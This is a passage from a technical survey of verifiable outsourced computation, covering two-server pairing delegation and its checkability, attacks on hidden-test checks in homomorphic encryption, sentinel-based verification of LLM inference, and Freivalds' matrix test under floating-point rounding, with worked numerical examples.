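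3. The client checks that both servers returned the correct pairings for the test queries, which it has in its table. If any test answer is wrong, it outputs "error".
4. Otherwise, it computes e(A, B) = α₁ · α₂⁻¹ · α₃⁻¹ · λ⁻¹ · δ, where λ = e(v₁V₁, v₂V₂) also comes from the table.

To see why the formula works, take q = 101 and let A and B have the labels 3 and 5, so the right answer is 15. Suppose V₁ = 2, V₂ = 4, v₁ = 6 and v₂ = 7. Then v₁V₁ = 12, v₂V₁ = 14 and v₂V₂ = 28. The test pairs are (8, 9) and (10, 6).

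| Server | Purpose | Pair sent | Correct answer modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | α₁ | (15, 33) | 91 |
| U₁ | δ | (26, 4) | 3 |
| U₂ | α₂ | (5, 28) | 39 |
| U₂ | α₃ | (12, 9) | 7 |
| both | test | (8, 9) | 72 |
| both | test | (10, 6) | 60 |

The stored value λ is 12 × 28, which is 33 modulo 101. In labels, the recovery formula becomes

α₁ − α₂ − α₃ − λ + δ = 91 − 39 − 7 − 33 + 3 = 15.

This holds for any numbers. If a and b are the labels of A and B, α₁ expands to ab plus three unwanted terms. Subtracting α₂, α₃ and λ removes all three but also takes away v₂V₁V₂ and v₁V₁V₂, and δ puts those two back.

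The inputs stay secret only if the two servers don't share what they receive. The client adds 12 to its secret 3 and sends U₁ the sum, 15, which reveals nothing about A without the 12. But the client sends the 12 to U₂, so anyone who sees both servers' lists can recover both secret inputs by computing 15 − 12 = 3 and 33 − 28 = 5.

Sending every query to both servers and comparing the answers would expose any false value if at most one server deviates, but each server could then work out A and B. Only the test queries, which are unrelated to A and B, can safely go to both.

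### The objection

Liu and Cao (2015), in *A Note on "Efficient Algorithms for Secure Outsourcing of Bilinear Pairings"*, object that the client's equations "cannot filter out some malformed values". They write the test as two equations, β₁ = β̂₁ and β₂ = β̂₂, where β₁ and β₂ are U₁'s answers to the test queries and β̂₁ and β̂₂ are U₂'s. (These symbols are unrelated to the β of checkability.) Neither equation contains A, B, or any of the four values from which the client computes e(A, B).

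In their example, U₁ answers both test queries and α₁ correctly but returns a random value ρ in place of δ. Both equations hold. The client goes on to compute the true pairing multiplied by ρ · δ⁻¹, and outputs that as the answer. (They draw ρ from the integers modulo q, although it should be an element of the target group. The argument works just as well with that correction.)

In the numerical example, if U₁ returns 50 instead of 3, the test answers are still 72 and 60, so the client accepts and computes 91 − 39 − 7 − 33 + 50 = 62 instead of 15. The client would also accept any other false value and get a wrong result, because the formula adds δ at the end and nothing else depends on it.

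The algebra is correct. It is the problem of the client that asks for the same answer twice, in a less obvious form.

### What the original scheme claims

Liu and Cao list the two real queries first and do not mention the random order. If the client sent the queries in that fixed order, U₁ would know that the second query is never a test and could falsify its answer every time without risk of detection, so the scheme would have β = 0.

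The attacked paper, by Chen and colleagues, instead states for each server that the client queries it "in random order". Each pair looks like two random points, so U₁ cannot tell which of its four queries are tests. If it falsifies one answer, the client catches it with probability 1/2, because two of the four queries are tests. If it falsifies two, it escapes only when it chooses the one pair of queries out of six that avoids both tests. If it falsifies three or four, the client always catches it. So while the tests stay hidden, a server that falsifies answers has at most a 1/2 chance of escaping detection.

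Chen and colleagues claim that figure. Their theorem gives the scheme β = 1/2, and their security proof assigns a probability of 1/2 to the case in which one dishonest server corrupts the output and the client fails to notice. Liu and Cao present the same case as a flaw but don't mention the claimed figure.

A smaller difference is in the test. The client in the original scheme compares the answers with the correct values in its table, whereas in the note it compares the two servers' answers with each other. If at most one server deviates, both versions catch the same false answers, but the client needs the stored values to tell which server gave them.

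The note shows that the equations contribute nothing on their own and that the whole guarantee comes from the servers not knowing which queries are tests. This does not refute the theorem, but a reader told only that the scheme is secure as long as one server is honest could easily expect a stronger guarantee. The honest server protects the inputs, but the client still needs correct values from both servers to compute the right pairing.

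Chen and colleagues warn that a server's program can easily learn which queries are tests. Using a similar scheme for exponentiation as their example, they explain that an adversary who wrote the program and can capture all of the client's network traffic can identify the tests and pass that information to the program. The program then answers the tests correctly and returns random values for the other queries. It is never caught, and the security model offers no guarantee. The rule that the adversary and the programs cannot communicate without the client's knowledge is meant to exclude this attack, so the check depends on that rule as much as the privacy does.

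### An even chance in each run

If a server falsifies one answer in every run and the runs are independent, its chance of never being caught halves with each run, from 1 in 2 after one run to 1 in 1,024 after ten and 1 in 1,048,576 after twenty. A vendor whose software misbehaves regularly will soon lose its customers, as Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya expected.

Twenty rounds of Freivalds' test with 0/1 vectors give the same one-in-a-million figure, but they all test one matrix, so a wrong matrix is very unlikely to pass them all. Twenty runs of the pairing scheme test twenty different answers. A server that cheats in only one of them still escapes with probability 1/2, and the nineteen honest runs provide no evidence about the false answer. Even a server that cheats in every run until the client catches it will, on average, get one false result accepted first.

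Adding test queries reduces the chance of undetected cheating only slowly. With 98 test queries alongside the two real ones, a server that falsified one answer at random would still escape detection one time in fifty.

The effect of a single false result depends on how the client uses it. Chen and colleagues apply their scheme to verifying a signature, where the client computes two pairings and checks whether they are equal. A random error in either one makes the client reject a valid signature. They also apply it to encryption, where the sender uses the pairing to mask the message. If the pairing is wrong, the recipient cannot recover the message, and the sender gets no warning. Decryption is safer in this respect because it ends with a separate consistency test, which a wrong pairing would almost certainly fail.

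A β of 1/2 may be tolerable for a client who can repeat a failed signature check. It is a poor guarantee if one wrong answer does lasting damage, because an attacker who needs only one success has no reason to care about staying in business.

### A remedy that removes the check

To repair the scheme, Liu and Cao propose specifying that both servers are semi-honest. Under their definition, a semi-honest server may copy the values it sees, but it always returns correct outputs and cannot conspire with the other server. The ordinary definition does not cover conspiracy.

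The answers are correct by assumption under either definition, so Liu and Cao delete the test queries from their revised version. The client then needs one table entry per run instead of three, and each server computes two pairings instead of four. This is a reasonable scheme for hiding A and B from two servers that always compute correctly and never share information with each other, but it does not repair the check because it no longer checks anything.

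It also assumes there are no bugs or cost-cutting, which Chen and colleagues wanted their check to catch. Zhou, Afifi and Ren (2016) point out in *ExpSOS* that a scheme designed for malicious servers also works with semi-honest ones, but the reverse does not hold.

Liu and Cao also complain in the note that the model itself is "somewhat artificial", because servers that many clients share must be remote. The client then has to encrypt its traffic to both servers, which could take more work than outsourcing the pairing saves. They would rather have a weak chip use a nearby trusted machine, as a SIM card uses the phone around it. Eleven years later, Pérez Keilty also calls the model "somewhat artificial" and adds that a hardware wallet with a single USB connection may have no way to reach two servers. These objections to the setting are fair, but a trusted machine nearby doesn't help someone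 who rents computing power because they have none of their own.

### An equation that contains the answer

The scheme Chen and colleagues were trying to improve on has a much stronger check than theirs. *Secure Delegation of Elliptic-Curve Pairing* (Chevallier-Mames, Coron and colleagues, 2010) uses one server, hides A and B from it and lets the client detect cheating. Its equation ties the real answer to every value the server returns.

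The client knows e(P₁, P₂) from the start. It picks secret random numbers g₁ and g₂ and asks for three pairings:

- α₁ = e(A + g₁P₁, P₂)
- α₂ = e(P₁, B + g₂P₂)
- α₃ = e(A + g₁P₁, B + g₂P₂)

From these it computes

e(A, B) = α₁^(−g₂) · α₂^(−g₁) · α₃ · e(P₁, P₂)^(g₁g₂).

It then picks four more secret numbers a₁, r₁, a₂ and r₂, asks for α₄ = e(a₁A + r₁P₁, a₂B + r₂P₂), and accepts only if

α₄ = e(A, B)^(a₁a₂) · α₁^(a₁r₂) · α₂^(a₂r₁) · e(P₁, P₂)^(r₁r₂ − a₁g₁r₂ − a₂g₂r₁).

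Take A = 3, B = 5 and q = 101 again, with g₁ = 2 and g₂ = 4. The server returns 5, 9 and 45, and the client computes −4·5 − 2·9 + 45 + 8 = 15. For the check, let a₁ = 2, r₁ = 7, a₂ = 3 and r₂ = 1. The client sends the pair (13, 16), and the correct reply is 208, or 6 modulo 101. The right-hand side is 6·15 + 2·5 + 21·9 − 81, which is also 208, so the client accepts.

Now suppose the server returns 50 instead of 45 for α₃. The client computes 20 instead of 15, and the right-hand side rises by 6·5 = 30, from 6 to 36. To pass, the server would also have to return 36 for α₄. For that it would need the value a₁a₂ = 6, which its queries do not reveal. In a group of realistic size, its chance of guessing correctly is negligible.

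Liu and Cao discuss this scheme as an example of a check that works. They reduce fooling it to finding two values X and Y, neither equal to 1, with Y = X^θ for an exponent θ that the server doesn't know. A server faces the same obstacle in *2G2T*. Chen and colleagues' summary of the scheme includes a step that Liu and Cao's omits, in which the client tests that α₁, α₂ and α₃ each belong to the target group before using them.

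The stronger check takes far more work. Chen and colleagues count the operations in both schemes.

| | One server (2010) | Two servers (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Client: exponentiations in the target group | 10 | 0 |
| Client: multiplications of a point by a number | 6 | 0 |
| Client: inversions in the target group | 2 | 0 |
| Client: additions of points | 4 | 5 |
| Client: multiplications in the target group | 6 | 4 |
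| Servers: pairings | 4 | 8 |
| Chance that a false answer escapes | negligible | up to 1/2 |

On some curves, multiplying a point by a number takes almost as long as a pairing, so a client that must do six of these multiplications gains nothing by outsourcing. Guillevic and Vergnaud (2014), in *Algorithms for Outsourcing Pairing Computation*, likewise write that the protocols from Chevallier-Mames and colleagues require much more computation on the weak device than computing the pairing directly.

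The comparison makes the two-server scheme look somewhat more efficient than it is, because it leaves out the work of preparing the table of random entries. For each pairing the client wants to outsource, a trusted machine must prepare three entries in advance, which takes about three pairings, three exponentiations and nine multiplications of points.

### Later schemes that claim to catch every deviation

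Researchers soon tried to raise β without such heavy work for the client. For exponentiation, Zhou and colleagues report that β rose from 1/2 to 2/3 in two-server schemes, and claim a probability close to 1 for their own one-server scheme. For pairings, *New Efficient and Flexible Algorithms for Secure Outsourcing of Bilinear Pairings* (Lin, Qu and Zhang, 2016) presents one scheme for the one-malicious model and another with adjustable checkability.

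Uzunkol, Kalkar and Sertkaya (2017), in *Fully Verifiable Secure Delegation of Pairing Computation*, attacked several recent schemes and found that none had both the security and the verifiability its designers claimed. They proposed VerPair, which they describe as fully verifiable. A year later Kalkar, Kiraz and colleagues, in *A More Efficient 1–Checkable Secure Outsourcing Algorithm for Bilinear Maps*, claimed β = 1 with only four point additions and six multiplications for the client. Both schemes still need two servers, at most one of them malicious, so β = 1 does not guarantee the client's safety if both are malicious.

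Di Crescenzo, Khodjaeva and colleagues (2020), in *Secure and Efficient Delegation of Pairings with Online Inputs*, return to a single server that may be malicious. In their simpler protocol, A and B are public. The client prepares random points U and P, the pairing v = e(U, P), a random number r and a secret number c between 1 and 2¹²⁸. Once it knows A and B, it asks for three pairings:

- w₀ = e(A, B)
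- w₁ = e(A, cB + P)
- w₂ = e(r(A − U), r⁻¹P)

It checks that w₀ and w₂ belong to the target group and that w₁ = w₀ᶜ · w₂ · v. The equation now includes the real answer w₀, raised to the secret exponent c. If w₀ is wrong, only one value of c can make the equation hold, and the server's queries reveal nothing about c. A false answer therefore passes with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

By their estimates for four curves, the client's work after it learns A and B is 16% to 33% of the work of computing the pairing itself. The corresponding variant from Chevallier-Mames and colleagues needs 96% to 172%. But the client has to compute a pairing in advance to prepare v, so it saves time at the moment of use without saving work overall.

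Pérez Keilty analyses two 2023 schemes that mistakenly dropped that preparation, one by Khodjaeva and Di Crescenzo and the other by Kalkar, Sertkaya and Tutdere. In both, the client computes nothing in the target group beforehand. In the second scheme, the client picks a secret r and asks for ρ = e(A, B) and γ = e(rA, B). It then checks that both values belong to the target group and that γ = ρʳ.

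This equation contains the real answer, under a secret exponent, but a server can always pass it with false values by raising both values to the same power. With labels 3 and 5 and r = 7, the honest values are 15 and 105, or 4 modulo 101. A server that doubles both returns 30 and 8. The client accepts 30 as the pairing because 7 × 30 = 210, which is 8 modulo 101. The server doesn't need to know r. By this measure the scheme is worse than the one Liu and Cao criticised, which catches a cheating server half the time.

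Pérez Keilty proves that the weakness is general. If the client only tests that the returned values belong to the target group and that certain products of their secret powers equal 1, the server can raise every returned value to the same power and always pass, because 1 raised to any power is 1. This attack fails against the earlier single-server schemes because their equations also contain a value that the client obtained independently (v in the 2020 protocol and e(P₁, P₂) in the 2010 one), which the server cannot rescale along with its own. Liu and Cao were therefore right that a sound equation needs the real answer, but the 2023 schemes met this requirement and still failed.

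A server with unlimited computing power could make the client in either 2023 scheme accept any pairing value. This can also undermine whatever uses the pairing. Pérez Keilty notes that if the client were checking a signature of the kind described above, such a server could return two equal values and make a forged signature pass.

Pérez Keilty, Aranha and colleagues (2025), in *That's AmorE*, use one preparation for many pairings and limit what the server can compute before the protocol ends. On one curve, when the client outsources pairings in batches of ten, each result takes it about a third of the work of computing a pairing itself. The protocol appeared at CRYPTO, a leading cryptography conference, with proofs of security. In December 2026 its designers posted a corrected version after an AI-assisted review by the company Artemis Software Works found two attacks. The first let a server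 forge results in a batch. The second, which also affected single pairings, recovered the client's long-term secret from a few rounds with related inputs. The corrected version gives each input in a batch its own secret number, disguises the long-term secret in a new way every round and restates one of the theorems with a new proof.

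## Hidden test values in encrypted computation and private inference

The test queries in the two-server pairing scheme are useful only while neither server can identify them. Cryptographers have built several checks that instead hide test values with homomorphic encryption, so the server cannot read anything it receives. Cheon and Jang (2025), in *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*, showed that a server can get false results past three of these checks without breaking the encryption.

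### Computing on unreadable data

In homomorphic encryption, the client keeps the decryption key and gives the server separate evaluation keys, which let it add and multiply encrypted numbers, called ciphertexts, without learning what they contain. For example, multiplying an encryption of 3 by an encryption of 5 gives an encryption of 15. One ciphertext often holds thousands of numbers in separate slots, and each addition or multiplication acts on every slot at once. Every operation adds some noise, which would eventually make the result unreadable even to the client. Fully homomorphic schemes include a step called bootstrapping that reduces the noise, so the server can perform any number of operations.

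*Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) points out that homomorphic schemes need malleable ciphertexts, which the server can turn into new, equally valid ciphertexts. The server can therefore substitute another function without the decryption revealing it. A homomorphic scheme cannot simply forbid changes to ciphertexts, since changing them is the server's job. The paper notes that virtually all fully homomorphic schemes and applications therefore assume a semi-honest server. If the server is malicious, the client may lose its privacy as well, because the server can exploit the missing check to recover the secret key over repeated exchanges.

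### Copies, challenges and a secret point

Sylvain Chatel, Christian Knabenhans and colleagues designed two checks for this setting, replication encoding (REP) and polynomial encoding (PE). They described the checks in *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics* (2022) and published them at a security conference as *VERITAS* (2024), with a software library of the same name.

In REP, the client spreads each input over many slots. It fills a secret, randomly chosen half of them with copies of the real value and the other half with challenges, random values for which it knows the correct results. Suppose the real value is 3, the function is f(x) = x², and there are eight slots:

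- encrypted input: 5, 3, 3, 8, 2, 3, 9, 3
- correct result: 25, 9, 9, 64, 4, 9, 81, 9

The client decrypts the result and checks that the challenges 5, 8, 2 and 9 gave 25, 64, 4 and 81. It also checks that the four copies agree, and accepts their common value as the answer.

The copies fix a weakness of the pairing scheme, where a server could falsify one answer and escape detection if that answer wasn't a test. A server that changes a single slot of a REP result will always fail, because it has either spoiled a challenge or made the copies disagree. A server that changes slots blindly passes only if it changes all four copies in the same way and leaves every challenge alone. There are 70 ways to choose four slots out of eight, and only one of them picks out the four copies. With 128 slots, there are about 10³⁷ ways to choose half of them.

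PE uses fewer slots. The client picks a secret number a and a random challenge r, and encodes the real value m as a line that equals m at 0 and r at a. The server receives encryptions of the line's two coefficients and computes f on the whole line. The result is a polynomial that should equal f(m) at 0 and f(r) at a.

Suppose m = 3, r = 17 and a = 7, with arithmetic modulo 101. The line is then 3 + 2X. If f squares its input, the correct result is 9 + 12X + 4X². At X = 0 this gives the answer, 9. At the secret point, X = 7, it gives 289, or 87 modulo 101, which matches 17². If the server changes only the 9 to 20, the value at X = 7 becomes 98, so the client rejects the result. To hide the change, the server would have to adjust the other coefficients so that the value at the secret point was still 87.

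For both encodings, *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics* states a theorem that a server with feasible computing power has only a negligible chance of cheating undetected. This is a far stronger guarantee than the pairing scheme's β of 1/2, but it requires the client to know the correct results for the challenges. With 128 slots, REP needs 64 challenges for each result, so computing all the challenge results itself would take the client more work than computing f(m) once. But the challenges reveal nothing about the real data, so the client can prepare their results in advance or have someone else compute them unencrypted, with an ordinary proof of correctness.

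The third scheme, vADDG, has a narrower use. Martin Albrecht and colleagues presented it in 2024 as the verifiable version of an oblivious pseudorandom function. In this kind of protocol, the server holds a secret key that defines a random-looking function, and the client learns the function's value on an input without revealing that input. The server first publishes some test inputs with their values and proves that the values are correct. The client then encrypts several copies of each real input, adds some of the test inputs, and sends everything in random order. The client accepts the results if all copies of an input give the same value, different inputs give different values, and the test inputs give their published values.

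With the suggested settings, a client makes eleven copies of each of its 105 real inputs and adds ten tests, for a total of 1,165 encrypted inputs. Albrecht and colleagues put the check's security at 80 bits, meaning that a cheating server should succeed with a probability of about 2⁻⁸⁰, or one in 10²⁴. This matches the chance of guessing which ten of the 1,165 inputs are the tests.

All three schemes assume that the server cannot treat test values and real values differently. *Verifiable encodings in multigroup fully homomorphic encryption* (2023), which builds on REP, argues that because the server can't tell copies from challenges, it can't tamper without being detected.

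### What Cheon and Jang found

That inference is wrong. Cheon and Jang found that the vADDG settings meant to give 80 bits of security give at most 10. With 10 bits, a cheating server would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, but Cheon and Jang calculate that a false result passes about 70% of the time if the encryption scheme supports the operations their attack needs.

When the client uses fully homomorphic encryption, a server can replace the real answer and pass either the REP or the PE check with probability 1. For PE, this assumes that the server can use a protocol from *VERITAS* in which the client helps keep the polynomials short. Without that help, the polynomials grow with every multiplication and the computation soon becomes impractical.

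The attacks on vADDG and REP use only the ciphertexts and evaluation keys that an honest server also needs, so the client has nothing it could withhold to prevent them. The server doesn't need to see any decrypted value or learn which earlier results the client accepted. The attacks on secret-key schemes mentioned in the first section relied on that kind of feedback, which a client could at least try to withhold.

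The attack on REP worked when Cheon and Jang tested it on a ride-hailing example from the *VERITAS* library. They had to use larger encryption parameters because the underlying software did not support bootstrapping. They gave only mathematical arguments for the attacks on PE and vADDG and did not run them, because PE would have needed bootstrapping and vADDG's verifiable version had no implementation.

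In the test on REP, honest computation took 2.5 seconds on a single processor thread and cheating took almost 24 minutes. A provider wouldn't save money with this attack, but someone who wants the client to accept a particular false answer might still use it. Cheon and Jang expect that GPUs could cut the attack time to a few seconds.

### Why hiding the tests was not enough

Soundness limits a server's ability to make the client accept wrong results. The proof sketch for REP derives it from the security of the encryption, which limits what the server can learn. Because the server can't distinguish copies from challenges, according to the sketch, it can cheat with only negligible probability.

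The argument is convincing for a server that picks slots and changes them blindly. But a server can also compute on the ciphertexts, which contain the hidden arrangement along with the data, and the result can depend on which values are tests even though the server never learns which they are. Such a computation does not break the encryption, so a proof that the server learns nothing cannot rule it out.

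The proof for *2G2T* avoids this gap because it covers every pair of values the server could return, however the server produced them. A soundness proof for a check on encrypted data must likewise cover every computation the evaluation keys allow, which is difficult because a fully homomorphic scheme is meant to allow any computation.

Limiting the server's operations is an obvious response, but vADDG already does this. It lets the server bootstrap only once, which was meant to prevent computations long enough for cheating. Cheon and Jang showed that a short computation is enough to cheat, and they conclude that such limits need more precise analysis before anyone relies on them.

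### Repairs

Cheon and Jang propose new settings for vADDG that should restore 80 bits of security against their attack. The number of tests rises from 10 to 14,196, and the client makes only five copies of each input. The total work per real input falls from about eleven encrypted inputs to about five. But the client has to send 136,687 real inputs together, so the repair doesn't help a client with only a few hundred.

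Cheon and Jang's patch for REP uses several secret keys and lowers the attacker's chance of success, but does not make it negligible. In experiments modelled on the patched scheme, false results passed in 0.8% of 1,000 attempts with 64 slots and 3.6% of 500 attempts with 32. Cheon and Jang call this very weak security that might suffice against a covert adversary, which cheats only if it is very unlikely to be caught. Chatel and colleagues had assumed this kind of adversary. Cheon and Jang offer no patch for PE.

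According to Knabenhans's web page for *VERITAS*, it makes encrypted computations verifiable with less than three times the usual computation. The page mentions neither the attack nor a fix. *Systematic Review on Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a 2026 survey, describes verifying that the server ran the intended algorithm as an open challenge.

### Getting verification from private inference

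Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, also base a check on secrecy. They assume that a user already runs a language model with public weights through a method that hides the prompt from the provider. This could be homomorphic encryption, a hardware enclave or secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute on shares of the data and none can read the data alone. The user can then hide a few test values in the prompt with little extra overhead.

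In their first protocol, the test values are three extra tokens, called sentinels, which the user places at random positions in the prompt. The user also sets the attention mask, which determines which tokens can influence one another, so that the sentinels and the real prompt do not interact. The provider runs the model and returns the logits at each position, which are the scores the model gives every possible next token. The user compares the logits at the sentinel positions with correct ones from a public table that a trusted party computed in advance. The provider may know the whole table, but not which entry the user chose or where the sentinels are.

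This works as a test of model identity because different models give very different logits. Pal and colleagues ran several Llama and Qwen models on 50,000 three-token sequences each and added up the absolute differences between their logits. Rounding on the GPU made an honest model differ from itself by at most 10.91. The smallest differences for altered models were much larger:

| Change to the model | Llama | Qwen |
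|---|---|---|
| One step of further training | 471 | 1,090 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| A different model of the same family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

A tolerance of 15 to 20, which they recommend, separates honest runs from every substitution they tried.

However, the sentinels provide little evidence about the rest of the prompt. If a provider skips one randomly chosen position out of 131, that position is not one of the three sentinels about 98% of the time. Pal and colleagues therefore advise against using this protocol alone with methods that let the provider handle positions separately, such as multi-party computation.

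The second protocol adds a test at every position. The user picks one of 100 noise patterns and mixes it into the numbers that represent each prompt token. After the model has run, a small trained predictor predicts the pattern from the model's output at each position. The user accepts the result only if every prediction is right and the sentinels pass too. The check now uses the real output, as it does in the better pairing schemes. On a Llama model with one billion weights, the noise did not make the model's predictions worse.

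The guarantee is still much weaker than those of the pairing schemes. A provider that skips a position has up to a 1 in 100 chance of passing by hitting on the right pattern by luck. Honest providers can also fail, since the predictor is right only about 99% of the time. If its errors at different positions were independent, an honest run on a 128-token prompt would pass every prediction only about 28% of the time. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol has neither perfect soundness nor perfect completeness.

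In a test on Llama-2-7B with a 128-token prompt, generating one token with the check took 22.1 seconds, using a two-party method called SIGMA to keep the prompt private. zkLLM, a system that produces cryptographic proofs of inference, took 369.7 seconds. For 100 tokens, the times were about 38 minutes with SIGMA and 10 hours with zkLLM. Almost all of the 22 seconds goes into keeping the prompt private, and the check adds little. Ordinary inference takes a fraction of a second per token. Verification therefore adds little time for users who already need private inference, but this method would be very slow for users who don't mind showing the provider their prompts.

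Both protocols are secure only if the inputs stay hidden. With multi-party computation, this means assuming that the parties do not all collude, since together they could read the prompt and find the tests. A cryptographic proof does not need this assumption. The user must also trust whoever supplies the table of logits and the trained noise modules.

Cheon and Jang's attacks target vADDG, REP and PE, and they do not show that either of Pal and colleagues' protocols fails. Pal and colleagues support their protocols by analysing particular ways to cheat, such as guessing the sentinels, skipping positions and substituting a cheaper model. They describe the resulting guarantees as statistical and not directly comparable to those of a cryptographic proof.

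## Matrix checks with rounded numbers

Freivalds' test needs a tolerance on AI chips because they normally round every result instead of computing exactly in a finite field. Any tolerance also lets some altered results through.

### How rounding breaks the equation

Computers usually store a real number in floating-point form, as a fixed number of leading digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point, as in 4.57 × 10³. After each addition or multiplication, the processor rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. The relative error of one rounding is at most ε, the machine precision. According to *half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16* (2018), ε is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the 32-bit format, about 5 × 10⁻⁴ in the 16-bit format fp16, and about 4 × 10⁻³ in bfloat16, which keeps only about three significant decimal digits.

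Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A GPU splits a long sum among many processing units, and different chips and programs split it differently. This is partly why language models can give varying answers even when they always choose the most probable token, a problem that Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines. Manufacturers also often document the arithmetic of their machine-learning circuits poorly. According to the survey *Floating-point arithmetic*, this makes it very difficult to prove anything about how an algorithm behaves on them.

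Freivalds' test is especially prone to this problem because it saves work by having the client compute A(Br) instead of (AB)r, and with rounding the two usually differ slightly. Take the one-entry matrix A = 1.23 and the row B = (4.57, 7.89), again rounding to three digits. An honest server returns C = (5.62, 9.70). If the client draws r = (1,1), it computes Br = 12.5 and A(Br) = 15.4, but Cr = 15.3, so it rejects C even though every entry is correctly rounded.

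### An exact test on real matrices

Lei, Liao and colleagues (2014) proposed a scheme with this problem in *Achieving security, robust cheating resistance, and high-efficiency for outsourcing large matrix multiplication*. The client outsources the product of an m × n matrix X and an n × s matrix Y, both of real numbers, to a server that may be malicious. To hide the matrices, the client shuffles their rows and columns and multiplies each entry by a ratio of secret numbers. The server multiplies the disguised matrices, and the client undoes the disguise to get Z. The client then applies Freivalds' test with l random vectors r of zeros and ones, and rejects Z if any entry of X(Yr) − Zr is nonzero for any r.

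The security theorem states the usual completeness guarantee and error bound of 2⁻ˡ, and both hold in exact real arithmetic. But even the paper's small worked example contains entries such as 12/7, which no binary format can store exactly.

Lei and colleagues tested the scheme in Matlab on matrices with entries between 0 and 1. At the largest size, with m = 2,400, n = 3,000 and s = 3,600, multiplying the matrices directly took 14 times as long as the client's share of the work with 20 rounds of checking, and 7 times as long with 80 rounds. They published running times but not how often an honestly computed product passed. They also listed an earlier protocol's restriction to finite fields as a drawback.

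Cao and Liu pointed out in *A note on "achieving security, robust cheating resistance, and high-efficiency..."* (2016) that rounding errors make the client reject an honest server. They estimate the error in row i of the test as about x̄ᵢȳᵢnsε, where x̄ᵢ and ȳᵢ are average entries of the two matrices, so the difference the client computes is not zero. The equation does hold over the real numbers, although Cao and Liu say it fails there. The test fails because the client's computer cannot do exact real arithmetic.

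To repair the test, they let u = X(Yr) and v = Zr, and accept Z if every row satisfies

|vᵢ/uᵢ − 1| ≤ λnsε,

where λ is a number that sets how tolerant the client is. They then argue that the repaired scheme is insecure. A malicious server computes the disguised product correctly but adds (χ − 1)ε to one entry, where χ is the base of the number system. In binary, χ is 2, so the server adds ε. For large matrices this change is almost certain to stay within the tolerance, and the client accepts a result that the server has altered.

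### What the altered entry proves

The alteration is no larger than ordinary rounding error, and often smaller. If X and Y contain random numbers between 0 and 1 and n = 1,000, a typical entry of their product is about 250. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ apart, so adding 6 × 10⁻⁸ would leave the stored number unchanged. An honest server with a different chip could easily return a result further from the exact answer. The example proves that an inexact result can pass, as it can in any check with a tolerance, but it does not show that a harmful result can pass.

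The tolerance is a more serious problem, because it grows with the size of both matrices. With n = s = 1,000, λ = 1 and 32-bit numbers, the tolerance λnsε is about 0.06, so the client accepts a relative error of up to 6% in each row of the test. At the largest size in the 2014 experiments, the tolerance would be 64%. In 64-bit arithmetic, Matlab's default, it would be about one part in a billion at that size. If the whole computation ran in bfloat16, the tolerance for n = s = 1,000 would be about 3,900, so a matrix of zeros would pass.

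A single entry can be wrong by much more than 6%. The test compares sums of about half the entries in a row, roughly 500 here. If those entries are all about the same size, a 6% error in the sum could come from one entry that is wrong by 30 times its correct value.

Honest rounding requires a far smaller allowance than this. Cao and Liu's error estimate grows with ns, but so does uᵢ, so their ratio is only about 2ε. They appear to have treated an absolute error as a relative one. A cautious worst-case analysis gives more than 2ε but far less than 6%. If all the entries are positive, each side of the equation involves about n + s successive roundings, so the two sides can differ by at most about 2(n + s)ε, or 0.024%.

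Entries of mixed sign, which are normal in neural networks, cause the opposite problem. The terms of uᵢ can nearly cancel, and dividing by the near-zero result turns a harmless rounding error into a huge relative error. The same formula can therefore be much too loose for one matrix and too tight for another.

Cao and Liu also consider moving the scheme to a finite field. Matrix multiplication there has turned out to be useful for neural networks, though they dismiss it as "of little practical importance". *Slalom* and *Maverick* both round weights and inputs to integers and then test the products exactly. A client that wants to keep the chip's native arithmetic instead needs a better way to choose a tolerance.

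### Freivalds' test with normal random numbers

*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) fills r with random numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The paper deals mainly with hardware faults but also suggests the method for untrusted clouds.

They compare it with an older method that checks the sums of each row and column. In their example, a memory fault swaps the two columns of the correct product [[5,6],[7,6]], giving [[6,5],[6,7]]. The row sums are still 11 and 13 and the column sums are still 12 and 12, so the older method cannot detect the fault. A random r detects it unless the two entries of r are equal. Entries chosen at random from 0 and 1 are equal half the time, but two exact draws from a normal distribution are equal with probability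 zero.

In exact arithmetic, any wrong product therefore fails with probability 1. With rounding, the client accepts if no entry of A(Br) − Cr is larger than a tolerance τ. Let D = AB − C, as before. Each entry of Dr is a normal random number whose standard deviation is the length of the corresponding row of D (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If σ is the length of the longest row, C passes with probability at most

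2Φ(τ/σ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. For errors much larger than the tolerance, this is about 0.8τ/σ. With k independent vectors, the client raises the bound to the power k.

| Size of the error, σ | Bound for one round | Bound for ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| τ/10 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| τ/2 | 95% | 63% |
| τ | 68% | 2.2% |
| 2τ | 38% | about 1 in 15,000 |
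| 10τ | 8% | about 1 in 100 billion |

Unlike the exact test, this one has no single error bound that covers every wrong answer. Repeating the test quickly catches errors larger than the tolerance τ, but hardly helps catch errors well below it. The theorem applies whenever C differs from AB, and in floating-point arithmetic even an honest server's C nearly always differs from AB. The client can tell honest results from wrong ones only by the size of the difference, so the guarantee depends on the client's choice of τ.

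### VeriAttn: a tolerance from honest runs

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the Gaussian test in a system called VeriAttn. As in *Slalom*, the client is a protected area of a processor, and the server is an untrusted GPU attached to it.

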